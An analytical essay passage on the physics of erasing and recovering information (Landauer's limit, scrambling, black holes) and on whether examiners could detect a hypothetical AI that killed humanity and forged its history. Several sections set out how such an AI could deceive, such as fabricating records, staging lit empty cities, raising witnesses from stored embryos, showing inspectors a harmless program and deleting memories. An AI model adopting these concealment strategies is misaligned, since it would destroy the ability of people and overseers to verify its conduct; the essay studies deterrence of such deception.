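Bennett suggests that anyone who wants particular information to last until the Sun becomes a red giant could record it in a durable digital medium and bury many copies in stable rock around the world, like nuclear waste. One reason he gives is to preserve evidence of a crime until it is safe to publish, which might discourage crime even under a despot. He acknowledged that his estimates were rough, and at the end of his 2006 lecture he called for serious research to measure these flows and find out what makes some large-scale information last.

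### Could the Earth be keeping a hidden copy?

Bennett raised several objections to his own argument. A continuous film of the Earth's whole surface, with a resolution of one millimetre and one millisecond and one bit per point, would take up about 3 × 10¹⁶ bits per square metre per year. New rock could hold about three million times that much. The way atoms freeze into place in a crystal also depends slightly on what is happening around them, so perhaps new rock automatically contains a *hash* of the state of the Earth. In computing, a hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If rock formed such a fingerprint, and if somebody could work back from it to the scene, it would provide a record of every crime committed in the open.

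Bennett's answer is "probably not". By the time an event on the surface affects the atoms in new rock, countless collisions have mixed its influence with everything else, and a small share of thoroughly mixed information reveals almost nothing about any small part of the original information. Someone who could read every atom in the crust would still lack the much larger share that had left as heat.

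He then considers the heat inside the Earth. His calculation counts only what crystals can hold firmly, but the vibrations of atoms throughout the planet have about a million times as much entropy as the Earth radiates in a year. If a killer destroyed a body deep underground, so that the heat went into the surrounding rock, could evidence of the death survive there for half a million years?

Again he thinks probably not, because heat deep in the Earth has no ready state like the smooth sand under a line of footprints. The vibrations there are *entangled* with radiation that left the planet long ago, so the heat and the radiation together may be in a definite state while the heat alone looks random. Without that radiation, an examiner could not know what the vibrations were like before the killing, and so could not see what had changed.

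Information about the past would be lost even without the disorder that sunlight constantly brings to the Earth. Bennett imagines replacing sunlight with a laser beam of the same power, which would bring in no entropy. The outgoing heat would look just as random as before. As a whole it would contain no entropy, but the correlations between its parts would be far too complicated for anyone to observe. So a quantum system can become random merely by letting information escape.

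Trapping the radiation wouldn't preserve the records either. Bennett (2019), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, imagines the Earth inside a perfectly reflecting box. Sunlight that bounces off an object normally carries many copies of the object's position into space. In the box, the Earth would absorb and re-emit that light again and again until everything reached the same temperature and the copies became unrecognisable. Heat radiation in balance with its surroundings contains no information about the objects it falls on. This is why pots in an evenly heated kiln can't be distinguished from the glow around them, and a potter who wants to see them has to shine in a light from outside.

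### Is an atrocity like a raindrop?

Bennett's *Entanglement, Decoherence, and the fate of Jimmy Hoffa* places the pattern of last week's rain at one extreme and facts copied too widely for anyone to conceal at the other. A raindrop makes one small crater. While the crater lasts, light carries images of it into space, but the next shower destroys the only lasting copy on the ground. Bennett says modern information technology has moved many more facts to the second extreme. He thinks this reduces privacy somewhat but deters crime and tyranny, and he would like every citizen to carry a camera.

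A secret murder can fall anywhere between these extremes. Bennett suggests that Hoffa's fate may now be nearly as irrecoverable as the rain, depending on how diligent and forgetful his enemies were.

An atrocity against a whole population can be widely known even though much of what it destroyed left no recoverable trace. Everybody knows that an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and no government could now hide it. But Bennett argues that the city also lost private thoughts, relationships between people and a few objects so completely that nobody could reconstruct them, even in principle, from the rubble and the survivors' memories.

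The bombing is still public partly because people keep writing and teaching about it. When the Chinese emperor Qin Shi Huang burned books in the third century BC, Confucian scholars had memorised many of the texts and later reconstructed them, although one, the *Classic of Music*, seems to have been lost. In Bennett's account, no one set out to destroy Sappho's poems on that scale, but people eventually stopped caring to copy them. An AI that killed all humans would also remove the people who preserve records. Ruined cities and a sudden change in the sediment might still record the disappearance for millions of years, much as the Cretaceous clay records the asteroid strike. But the decision to kill might be stored only in the memory of a few computers, and an actor could erase it largely by letting those machines decay.

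Widespread natural loss also helps the actor hide deliberate erasure. If most records vanish anyway, an examiner who finds no account of the last days of humanity can't treat the gap as proof of a cover-up. But this works only if the gap looks natural. An examiner who found detailed archives for the years before and after, but nothing for the months in between, would have good reason to suspect that somebody had removed the missing records.

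The strength of Bennett's argument also depends on where the examiner is. He and Ford, the futurist who holds that history is impossible to hide, both start from the fact that nobody can retrieve signals that have left the Earth. Ford concludes that the actor can never destroy these signals, while Bennett concludes that people on Earth can never read them. Both could be right, because the radiation that an examiner on Earth has lost is still travelling towards anyone in its path, though most of it is heat, which is far harder to interpret than a picture.

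### Does an escaped fact still have an answer?

Bennett first argues that people on Earth can't find out where an unrecorded raindrop fell. He then makes a much stranger claim, that once the last evidence has left Earth, they have little reason to believe it fell in one place and not another.

He imagines a raindrop that may land on the left (L) or on the right (R), with quantum chance deciding between them. Light bouncing off the drop makes copies of the answer. If quantum theory applies to everything, including the people watching, then a simplified version of the state of the world is

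(L LLLL + R RRRR) / √2.

The first letter in each term stands for everything on Earth that depends on where the drop fell, and the other four letters stand for copies travelling through space. Dividing by √2 gives the two outcomes equal weight. Every observer belongs to one of the two terms and sees the drop in the same place as the other observers in that term. Only an imaginary God outside the world would see both outcomes.

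Then the drop evaporates and its last copy leaves the Earth. The state becomes

E × (LLLLL + RRRRR) / √2,

where E, the state of the Earth, is now the same whichever way the drop fell. People may remember that it rained, but nothing around them depends on where this drop landed. Their relation to the two outcomes is now the same as an experimenter's relation to the two paths of an unobserved photon. Bennett concludes that for them both outcomes are equally real. In his 2008 lecture, Bennett called the distinction between what happened and what might have happened "transient and illusory", and asked whether the question of what became of Jimmy Hoffa could be as meaningless as the question of which path the photon took.

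Even if one accepts this reasoning, it applies to very few crimes, because it requires that nothing on Earth still depends on the outcome. That is believable for a raindrop, but a person's death changes other people's lives and who is born later, and a killer who remembers the act is a trace of it. To make its own guilt indefinite in Bennett's sense, an actor would have to lose every memory and effect that depended on what it had done. Even then, outsiders who had received the light would see a definite crime.

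Other physicists reject the conclusion even for raindrops. Bennett describes a version of the Copenhagen interpretation, a traditional reading of quantum theory in which measurement selects a single outcome. In this version, the selection happens irreversibly somewhere out in the sky. The drop therefore fell in one definite place, and people on Earth have merely forgotten where. Any old image of it that returned to Earth would agree with what they once knew. Bennett reports that the physicist Rüdiger Schack would rather believe in the reality of Sappho's lost poems than in the reality of the wave function, the mathematical object that contains both outcomes at once.

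Bennett later put more weight on events that leave no lasting record. In his 2019 lecture, he argued that all our experience may be impermanent in this way, so it is unreasonable to insist that nothing happens until somebody makes a permanent record of it. On that view, a victim's suffering was real when it happened, even if the evidence is later lost.

The two sides would expect the same observations on Earth. If an image of the drop did come back, both would expect it to show a single crater, and nobody could check the image because nobody would remember where the drop had fallen. Bennett leans towards the wave function but calls the choice "only a matter of taste".

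## The view that a false record can replace the true one

An actor that destroys evidence may leave a gap, and an examiner who notices it will wonder what used to be there. A forger fills the gap with a false history. If the examiner finds that history convincing and stops looking, the forger can leave many of the true traces in place.

An AI that wants a reputation for decency has a reason to keep humans alive and well, but it may be able to get the same reputation more easily through deception. It could kill everyone and fabricate evidence of a contented population, such as recorded conversations, census figures and city lights that come on every evening. Or it could keep people alive in misery and force them to smile whenever anybody is watching. Outside observers would find either deception hard to detect, because they would be judging the welfare of an unfamiliar species from very far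 away.

The possibility of easy forgery can remove an AI's incentive to behave well, even if nobody ever forges anything. Examiners who know that histories are easy to fabricate will expect fabrication, and they may ignore every good history, including the true ones. An AI that foresees this has nothing to gain from either treating humans well or forging a record, so it might take what it wants.

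### Making good conduct easy to check

One reply is that a well-behaved AI has nothing to hide and gains by making its conduct as easy to check as possible. It can invite outsiders in, let them talk to humans in private, and leave durable records in many places. If honest AIs routinely do this, one that refuses will look guilty.

The reply works only for kinds of openness that are harder for the guilty than for the innocent. Durable records are not enough, since a murderer can carve a false history into the same stone as anyone else. Private conversations with living humans are better, because examiners can ask thousands of people about things nobody thought to rehearse, and an AI that has killed everyone can't provide anyone to question.

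The AI might still be able to produce living witnesses to a false history. Suppose it stores human embryos and waits until it sees examiners coming. A ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light from a star 1,000 light years away takes about 1,111 years to arrive, while the light from its departure takes 1,000. That gives the AI about 111 years' notice, enough to raise about four generations who have known only kindness and sincerely believe the history they learned at school. If keeping humans takes the same resources each year and the ship arrives a million years after the killing, this imitation takes roughly a nine-thousandth of the resources needed for a million years of good treatment. Examiners can make the trick harder by travelling faster; at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would give the AI only about ten years' notice.

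An AI's openness is therefore weak evidence if it begins when the examiners arrive. The evidence would be much stronger if somebody the AI didn't control had been watching all along. The research organisation Forethought proposes such an arrangement in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founds. It would audit the colony's computer use and enforce a short list of universal rules, such as respect for property and a ban on creating suffering on an enormous scale.

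Forethought's reason is that distant conduct is very hard to check and punish. In its example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computations that Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy promises to run copies of Earl in exchange. From space, computers running copies of Earl would probably look much like computers running something else. Even if news of Andy's cheating gets out, it takes about 2 million years to reach Earl, who has been running Andy's computations the whole time.

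A nightwatchman would help with colonies founded after people had agreed on its design, but it could do nothing about an AI that had already killed the people who were going to install the nightwatchman.

### Light and messengers

An examiner also has to consider how a history reached it. In *The Long Term Future of History*, the economist Robin Hanson asks what civilisations could learn about each other across billions of light years. He estimates that aggressively expanding civilisations arise about 1 to 4 billion light years apart. Our civilisation might eventually get a dim view of a few tens to hundreds of others, covering roughly the first billion years of each. To learn more, it would have to rely on what they chose to send, as light or as stored data carried by physical emissaries.

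Emissaries are slower than light and reach fewer places, but they can carry far more data. However, recipients can't easily tell whether the data is what the original civilisation sent, especially if several others have passed it along. Hanson thinks recipients can be more confident that nobody has changed data sent by light. He suggests that a civilisation's best source on its own past might be hash-protected signals that it once sent to distant aliens, who reflected them back.

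This argument concerns tampering in transit, so it doesn't rule out a sender who lies. An AI in control of Earth could broadcast a false history, which would arrive exactly as the AI composed it. Light that nobody meant as a message, such as the flash of a weapon, is more useful to an examiner because it may contradict the broadcast. But the AI could stage some of that light too, by keeping the lamps on in empty cities.

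A reader of Hanson's essay raised a different difficulty, about price. Suppose a civilisation, Beta, offers to sell its neighbour Alpha the early history of a third civilisation, Gamma. Alpha can't distinguish a true history from a good fake. If it pays more than a fake costs to produce, Beta or Gamma can profit by inventing one. Alpha should therefore pay slightly less than the cost of a fake, but that may not cover the cost of bringing the true data to the border, in which case nobody will supply it.

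The reader made an exception for agents that follow "logical decision theory", which roughly means choosing as if one were also choosing for every agent that reasons the same way. A seller that follows this theory might stay honest because it realises that if it cheated, all similar sellers would cheat too, and nobody would buy from any of them.

The same limit applies to reputations. Suppose examiners reward a good record with benefits worth *R* and can never detect a forgery. Treating humans well takes resources worth *C* from the AI, and faking the record takes resources worth *F*. The reward has to be greater than *C* to make good treatment worthwhile, but less than *F* to keep forgery from being profitable. Both conditions can hold only if faking a good record takes more resources than earning one.

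### How likely does discovery have to be?

Examiners who catch even a few forgers can do much better. Let *p* be the probability that somebody discovers the forgery, and let *L* be what the AI would then lose, including the reward it had hoped for. A forger pays *F* at the outset and expects to lose *pL* later, so honesty is cheaper when

*C* < *F* + *pL*,

or equivalently when *p* > (*C* − *F*) / *L*.

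Suppose the AI loses 1 unit by treating humans well, 0.1 by faking it and 100 if the forgery is exposed. Honesty is then the better choice once *p*, the chance of exposure, exceeds 0.9 / 100, or 0.9 per cent. The AI would do better to treat humans well even if 99 out of 100 such forgeries succeeded. The table shows results for other numbers, with the loss from good treatment kept at 1.

| Cost of faking (*F*) | Loss if exposed (*L*) | Honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above |
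|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | No chance is high enough |
| 1.5 | Any | Honesty pays even if discovery is impossible |

The penalty for exposure, *L*, affects the AI's choice far more than the resources forgery requires. If *L* is 100, reducing those resources to zero raises the threshold only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. If *L* falls below 0.9, the AI would choose forgery even if it were certain that somebody would find out.

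The probability *p* has to include the chance that the AI ever faces judgement. If the AI puts that chance at one in eight, as in the earlier example about Ford's argument, examiners need to catch 7.2 per cent of forgeries instead of 0.9 per cent. Delay weakens the threat further. If the AI cares half as much about a loss for every million years of delay, a penalty of 100 that arrives after 2 million years counts as only 25. With both adjustments, examiners have to catch about 29 per cent of forgeries.

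However, *L* could be far more than 100 times *C*. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI that hopes to settle all of it gives up at most one star in 100 billion by leaving humans the Sun. If it would lose 1 per cent of the galaxy by being exposed, that loss (*L*) is a billion times what it gives up by behaving well (*C*). A one-in-a-billion chance of discovery would then be enough to deter it, even if faking took no resources. But lost resources may not be the main drawback of sparing humans, who might build a competing AI. An AI that feared this would put *C* much higher.

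### When a good record becomes worthless

A chance of discovery that deters an AI may still be far too low for examiners to learn much from checking its records. Suppose 500 AIs have treated their creators well and another 500 have killed theirs and forged good records. If examiners catch 0.9 per cent of forgeries, they will reject four or five of the 1,000 records, and 50.2 per cent of the rest will be true, compared with 50 per cent before the check. If they caught 90 per cent of forgeries, 91 per cent of the remaining records would be true.

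More generally, let *g* be the share of AIs that have behaved well, and suppose that all the others forge their records. If examiners catch a fraction *d* of the forgeries and never reject a true record, the share of accepted records that are true is

*g* / [*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*)].

When *d* is zero, this is just *g*, and a good record is worthless as evidence.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a similar problem with used cars. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing. The seller asks $8,000 and insists that the car works. A buyer who can't tell the difference should accept only if at least 80 per cent of such cars work. If only half do, the car is worth $5,000 on average, so even an honest seller can't get $8,000.

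An examiner who distrusts all records in this way also stops rewarding good ones, so a forger has no reward to lose and an honest AI gains nothing from its honesty. The same conditions can therefore lead to two different outcomes. If examiners trust good records and punish the forgers they catch, AIs may behave well and justify that trust. But AIs have no reason to earn good records if examiners ignore them, and the distrust is then justified too.

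The trusting outcome is also fragile if checking is expensive. When the threat of discovery deters everyone, examiners find no forgeries and are tempted to stop looking. Once they stop, AIs have a reason to forge records again. Examiners would have to either keep paying for checks that never seem worth the money or accept that some AIs will cheat.

### Planted traces

The physics of traces doesn't rule out forgery, because it rests on the assumption, which Rovelli states openly, that nobody planted the traces. In his example of a room with balls and pendulums, somebody could have set a pendulum swinging by hand. The push would also use up energy and raise entropy, and the swing would die away as slowly as it would after a collision. All of Rovelli's conditions for a trace would hold, but an observer who inferred a collision would be wrong.

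In *A Non-Idealised Account of Records*, the philosopher Lucy Mason examines what makes records reliable. She starts from David Albert's account, in which we read a record by comparing it with a known ready state, such as smooth sand before someone leaves footprints. Mason objects that many things act on any real object and their effects overlap. On her account, a record is informative only if its connection with one past event stands out against the noise, meaning changes with irrelevant causes.

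Redundancy makes it possible to detect and correct errors in a record. A single blue pixel in a digital photograph could be an error, but thousands of blue pixels together show a sky, and a lone black pixel among them is probably a speck of dust on the camera. Computers similarly protect data by storing several copies. If each of three copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about three times in 10,000.

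That calculation applies to accidental damage, which rarely alters two copies in the same way. A forger who can change all three will make them agree, and a majority vote will then select the false version. Redundancy does give the forger more work, because any copy the forger misses will conflict with the rest. But if the forger changes two copies and misses the third, an examiner who goes by the majority will reject the true one.

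Finding a record that confirms the others doesn't solve the problem, since a forger can write that one too. Writing about chance rather than fraud, Wolpert and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from lab notebooks alone that the squiggles in them describe experiments that really took place, so the reader has to assume it. The second law of thermodynamics offers a reason to trust records, perhaps the only one, but scientists' evidence for that law consists of records.

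The philosopher Bertrand Russell pointed out that there is no logical contradiction in supposing that the world began five minutes ago, complete with people who "remember" a past that never happened, though he did not mean this as a serious theory. Wolpert and colleagues describe a physical counterpart, the 1000 CE hypothesis, in which the entropy of the universe fell by chance to a minimum in the year 1000 and has been rising ever since. Our records of the past thousand years would be accurate, but any apparent remains of earlier times would be products of chance. Every experiment since the year 1000 would still support ordinary physics, so nobody could refute the hypothesis by arguing that it undermines the evidence for the physical laws it assumes.

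A forger could use the same pattern, keeping an honest record of everything after a certain date and inventing what came before. But it would have a harder task than whatever produced Russell's world. That world includes the examiner's own memories, so no observation could count against it. A forger works inside a universe it didn't make, and its story has to agree with any evidence the examiner brings, such as old telescope images of Earth. Forging the record also leaves new traces.

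An examiner has more reason to worry about forgery than about Russell's world. Physics alone can't rule out false records that arose by chance, but an examiner who assumes a low-entropy past has already excluded them. That assumption doesn't exclude forgery, and an AI with a crime to hide has a motive to forge and perhaps the means, so the probability of forgery might be one in ten or higher.

### Reading minds instead of histories

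If histories are so easy to fake, powerful AIs might prefer other ways of judging each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of their online supplement, that AIs could inspect each other's minds to check whether they are trustworthy. If that were too difficult, they might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. Or two AIs could jointly oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent their interests.

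Yudkowsky and Soares describe how MIRI researchers used the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2014 to study a simplified version of mind-reading. In this standard puzzle, two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Each prisoner serves less time by informing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual silence to mutual betrayal.

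Computer programs played this game after reading each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates (stays silent) if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages.

This looks circular, since each FairBot's choice depends on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves it. If a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", the theorem implies that it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If X is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, making X true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. Both FairBots then find a proof and cooperate, without knowing anything about each other's past.

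This kind of trust may not help humans. MIRI also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs like FairBot but betrays certain "suckers" that would let it get away with betrayal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI of this kind to a car dealer who is honest only with customers who can tell whether a car works. They also doubt that robbing humans would hurt an AI's reputation with other AIs, just as taking eggs from a hen doesn't make people think a farmer is a thief. An AI might reliably keep its promises to other AIs while exploiting anyone too weak to check on it, and another AI that read its mind could confirm both and still be happy to deal with it.

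Examiners who cared about the humans for their own sake would want to know more. They could search the AI's memory for evidence of what it had done, but the AI might have deleted those memories first. They could still ask whether it would be willing to kill weaker beings now, though it might have altered that part of its mind too.

Inspection is also dangerous for whoever permits it. A visitor who can read an AI's mind may learn its abilities, goals and weaknesses. Two AIs that have just met don't know which is more advanced. The weaker one risks giving a stronger rival the means to defeat it, and the stronger one may be able to build a mind that looks trustworthy while hiding its real aims. A thriving human population is safer to show a stranger, who can study it without learning how the AI works.

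Building a third AI together would avoid some of this exposure, particularly if both sides handed over power in small steps, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The two sides would still have to make sure that the machine they switched on was the one they had agreed to build.

FairBot doesn't have this problem, because the rules of the game guarantee that each program receives the other's real code. An actual AI could show its visitors a harmless program on one computer while running a different one elsewhere. To rule this out, the visitors would need physical evidence of what all its computers were doing and had been doing before they came, and the AI might have forged that evidence too.

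## What it takes to destroy a trace or undo its loss

A forger is safer if the true traces are gone, but the laws of motion never destroy information completely. The text of a burned letter survives in principle, like that of the burned book mentioned earlier. In practice, people have long burned letters to keep secrets, and it usually works.

Burning a document hides its words because they survive only in the exact state of everything the fire affected, and an examiner never has all of that. Someone can hide a fact by spreading the evidence until the part an examiner can reach is too small to reveal it.

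### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that erasing information must produce. Take a memory that holds either a 0 or a 1, and an operation that sets it to 0 whichever it held before. The memory had two possible states and now has one. Since the laws of motion can't merge two states, something outside the memory must now depend on what the memory used to hold. The entropy of the surroundings therefore rises by at least one bit, which is *k* ln 2 in physical units (*k* is Boltzmann's constant). If this entropy leaves as heat at temperature *T*, the amount of heat is at least

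*kT* ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at 300 K, or 27 °C. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, adds that the entropy can also leave in other ways, for example by disordering the positions of things nearby.

Erasing 10²¹ bits, Bennett's estimate of all the data people stored in 2009, would take about 3 joules at Landauer's limit, enough to lift a 300-gram book by one metre. The world now stores roughly 9 zettabytes of digital data, if other countries store data in the same proportion to their output as China does, and wiping all of it would take about 200 joules at the limit. Real machines use far more energy than that, but even one that used a million times the limit could erase the 10²¹ bits with less than a kilowatt-hour of electricity.

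*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes an experiment, first reported in 2012, that tested the limit on single bits. A laser switched rapidly between two spots in a cell of water and held a silica bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, at one spot or the other. One spot stood for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser so that the bead could cross between the spots, moved the cell so that the water pushed the bead towards 0, and turned the laser up again. Slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure, the average heat came to 0.72 *kT*, close to the predicted 0.693 *kT*. Some individual runs released less than the limit because random kicks from water molecules helped push the bead, so the limit applies only to the average.

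Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a microscopic lever that a feedback circuit held in one of two positions about ten nanometres apart. They can get within 1 per cent of the limit if an erasure lasts about a fifth of a second. Faster erasures need more work, and the excess is inversely proportional to the time taken, at least until the erasure is too quick for the lever to shed its heat. Their figures imply that an erasure lasting 20 milliseconds takes about 28 per cent more work than the limit. Erasing quickly therefore takes somewhat more work than erasing slowly, but both amounts are trivial.

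In another lever experiment, described in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit with only 78 per cent of the work that Landauer's limit seems to require. Their circuit switched the lever's resting position slightly late each time the lever crossed the middle, which drew energy out of the lever. To do this, the circuit had to store which side the lever had come from. Dago and Bellon conclude that Landauer's limit still holds once this stored information is included. In the extreme case, the erasure itself would take no work, but the circuit would still hold the bit, and clearing the circuit would take the full *kT* ln 2. The method therefore doesn't help to hide a trace, because it depends on keeping a record somewhere else.

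Bennett points out that if two memories are known to hold the same data, a computer can clear one by subtracting the other from it, and can undo this by adding it back. No states merge, so there is no minimum energy for this step. Only erasing the last copy has to release heat, so the minimum energy needed to purge a million copies of a file is the same as for one.

The actor's main obstacle to erasing the record of a crime is finding every copy, not supplying the energy to destroy them. It could avoid searching through files by wiping every storage device, but it would still have to find all the devices, including any buried or launched into space. It would also have to find traces outside computers, such as footprints, bones and reflections, and no list of these exists.

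### Where erased information goes

Landauer's argument also implies that erasure moves information elsewhere. In the experiment with the bead, the motion of the water afterwards depends very slightly on which side the bead started from.

The same happens with larger traces. The stone that fell from a cliff in the earlier example raised the entropy of the soil by about 3.5 × 10²² bits. Removing that entropy with a refrigerator could take as little as about 100 joules, roughly the energy the stone delivered, and somebody could then fill in the dent. But the refrigerator would have warmed the air behind it, and the exact state of that air would depend on whether the stone had fallen.

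Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, observed information spreading in this way in a gas of ultracold rubidium atoms. They prepared two thin clouds, each about a twentieth of a millimetre long, that could exchange atoms, then raised a barrier between them, which left the gas out of balance. The team treated one stretch of the gas as the system and the rest as its surroundings, and followed both for up to 65 milliseconds. The entropy of the stretch rose, as though it were losing information, while very little energy flowed in or out. The largest contribution to the irreversible change was a growing correlation between the stretch and its surroundings. The gas as a whole still contained the information missing from the stretch.

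To recover an erased fact, an examiner has to measure the surroundings as well as the place where the fact was recorded. The region to be measured keeps growing, because the warm air heats the walls, the walls radiate, and some of the radiation leaves the planet.

### Running events backwards

Physicists can reverse this spread in some small systems. One example is the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950. Hydrogen nuclei behave like tiny magnets, and in a strong magnetic field they turn like spinning tops. A pulse of radio waves makes them turn in step, so together they give off a signal. Because the field is never perfectly even, some nuclei turn faster than others. They soon get out of step, and the signal fades. In the simplest version of the experiment, a second pulse flips all the nuclei over, which puts the fastest ones behind the slowest. After as much time as passed between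 the pulses, the fast ones catch up and the signal briefly returns.

The original order was still present just before the second pulse because each nucleus had kept turning at its own steady rate, but a measurement of the total signal alone would not have shown it. Hahn didn't need to know any of these rates, because one pulse acted on every nucleus at once. The echo gets weaker as the wait gets longer, because the nuclei also disturb each other at random and the pulse can't undo that.

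In 2025, Google's researchers reversed a much more thorough kind of mixing in an experiment called Quantum Echoes. They used qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Mi and Kechedzhi explain in *A verifiable quantum advantage* (2025) that the team began with 103 independent qubits and applied a random sequence of operations that linked them all together. The team then applied the inverse operations in the opposite order, which returns the qubits to their starting state if nothing disturbs them in between. When the team altered just one qubit before running the sequence backwards, the whole system ended up in a very different, chaotic state.

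The reversal kept differences between random sequences visible for much longer. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2025) reports that, without the reversal, the variation in measurements from one sequence to another fell below 0.01 after nine rounds of operations, but with it the variation was still above 0.01 after 20 rounds.

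In the team's most demanding test of the reversal, on 65 qubits, the chip took 2.1 hours for each sequence. The researchers estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need 3.2 years to calculate the same result. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) reports that another leading simulation method is also impractical for this calculation.

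Google's team could undo the mixing because they had chosen every operation, knew its inverse, and could apply it to every qubit before much information leaked out of the chip. But errors build up quickly. In a separate test of the chip, Google Quantum AI and collaborators estimated a fidelity of 0.001 after 40 rounds, or roughly one chance in a thousand that no error had occurred. A letter, by contrast, contains more than 10²³ atoms, nobody chose the sequence of collisions that burned it, and much of the light from the flames has escaped. A small mistake in the starting point would lead back to the wrong past, just as moving a few molecules was enough to spoil the reversal of Elga's egg.

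### How much of the smoke an examiner needs

In *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers someone who burns the only paper on which their secrets are written. He says no technology people can seriously envision would recover the text. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid recovery, because entropy could fall in the region of the fire if it rose elsewhere, but recovery would require "a staggering level of control" over that region. Aaronson won't rule out that a civilisation in the very far future could do it, and he suggests that such a civilisation might even reconstruct thoughts the writer never put on paper.

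One of Aaronson's readers objected that an examiner doesn't have to unburn the letter, because it could measure the remains and simulate the fire backwards on a computer. Aaronson replied that having detectors that could measure everything accurately enough would in practice amount to complete control of the region. An examiner with complete measurements would only have to run the equations backwards. If the measurements were incomplete, it could check which possible pasts fitted them, but chaos would often make the facts it wanted impossible to determine, however much computing power it had. Aaronson knows of no result that sets a minimum energy for undoing a quantum measurement, and he regards knowledge and control as the main obstacles.

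He also estimates how incomplete the measurements can be. Suppose the examiner doesn't know *N* bits about the past, and chaotic motion has mixed them thoroughly. Each new bit the examiner observes halves the number of possible pasts. But the remaining pasts are a random selection, so they differ on almost any particular fact until only a few are left.

In a simplified example, 20 unknown bits describe the past. One records whether an AI ordered a killing, and the other 19 record irrelevant details. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible pasts. The mixing randomly matches each past with a different present, and the examiner knows the rule. After observing some bits of the present, the examiner lists every past that fits and guesses whichever answer about the killing is true in most of them.

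| Bits observed | Pasts still possible | Chance of guessing correctly about the killing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 51% |
| 15 | 32 | 57% |
| 17 | 8 | 64% |
| 19 | 2 | 75% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |

An examiner with half of the evidence learns almost nothing, and one with all but the last bit is still wrong a quarter of the time. Cleland's detective, by contrast, may convict on a single flake of skin. For a real fire, *N* is closer to 10²³ than to 20, and the examiner needs all but a few of those bits. Bennett's estimate that the Earth radiates away nearly all the information about events on it therefore matters a great deal for facts whose traces have already mixed with the rest of the heat.

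Quantum information can be even harder to recover. According to Aaronson, an examiner learns essentially nothing about the original qubits before measuring at least half of all the qubits that took part in the mixing. Suppose 20 secret qubits mix with 980 others whose starting state the examiner knows. If these were ordinary bits, slightly more than 20 observations would be enough, because only 20 bits were unknown, but with qubits the examiner needs at least 500. One explanation is that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. After thorough mixing, any group of 400 qubits is as good as any other, so if 400 were enough to restore the secret, two people could take separate groups of 400 and each produce a copy.

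### A black hole as a hiding place

Someone trying to destroy evidence could throw it into a black hole, which may be the most thorough kind of scrambler in nature. In *Black holes as mirrors*, Hayden and Preskill (2007) imagine that Alice wants to destroy a diary. Her opponent, Bob, is a forensic scientist who can restore burned pages from their ashes and smoke, so she drops the diary into a large black hole.

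Black holes slowly lose mass by giving off a faint glow called Hawking radiation. Many physicists now expect this radiation to contain, in scrambled form, the information about everything that fell in. The standard formula for the time a black hole of mass *M* takes to evaporate is

*t* = 5120π*G*²*M*³ / (*ħc*⁴),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *c* is the speed of light. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun this comes to about 2 × 10⁶⁷ years. (Aaronson gives 10⁷⁰, which is several hundred times too long.) A black hole ten times as heavy lasts a thousand times longer.

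Alice would seem to be safe until close to the end of that time, but Hayden and Preskill found that she may not be. They begin with a simplified black hole made of ordinary bits. Bob knows all the bits that were there before the diary fell in, and he knows the rule by which the hole mixes them. If the diary has *k* bits and Bob has read *s* bits of radiation, the chance that some wrong diary would also fit what he has read is at most

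2ᵏ × 2⁻ˢ = 2⁻⁽ˢ⁻ᵏ⁾.

With ten bits more than the length of the diary, this falls below one in a thousand. The threshold is the same as for the burned letter, but here *N* is only the length of the diary, because Bob already knows everything else. An actor that relies on mixing therefore relies on the examiner's ignorance of the other ingredients.

A quantum black hole gives the same result if it has also lost half of its original entropy and Bob has collected the radiation it gave off earlier. He then needs only slightly more than *k* further qubits. A black hole with the Sun's mass contains about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits, so it emits an average of roughly 200 bits a second over its lifetime. If Alice chose an old one, Bob could recover a one-megabyte diary in about ten hours.

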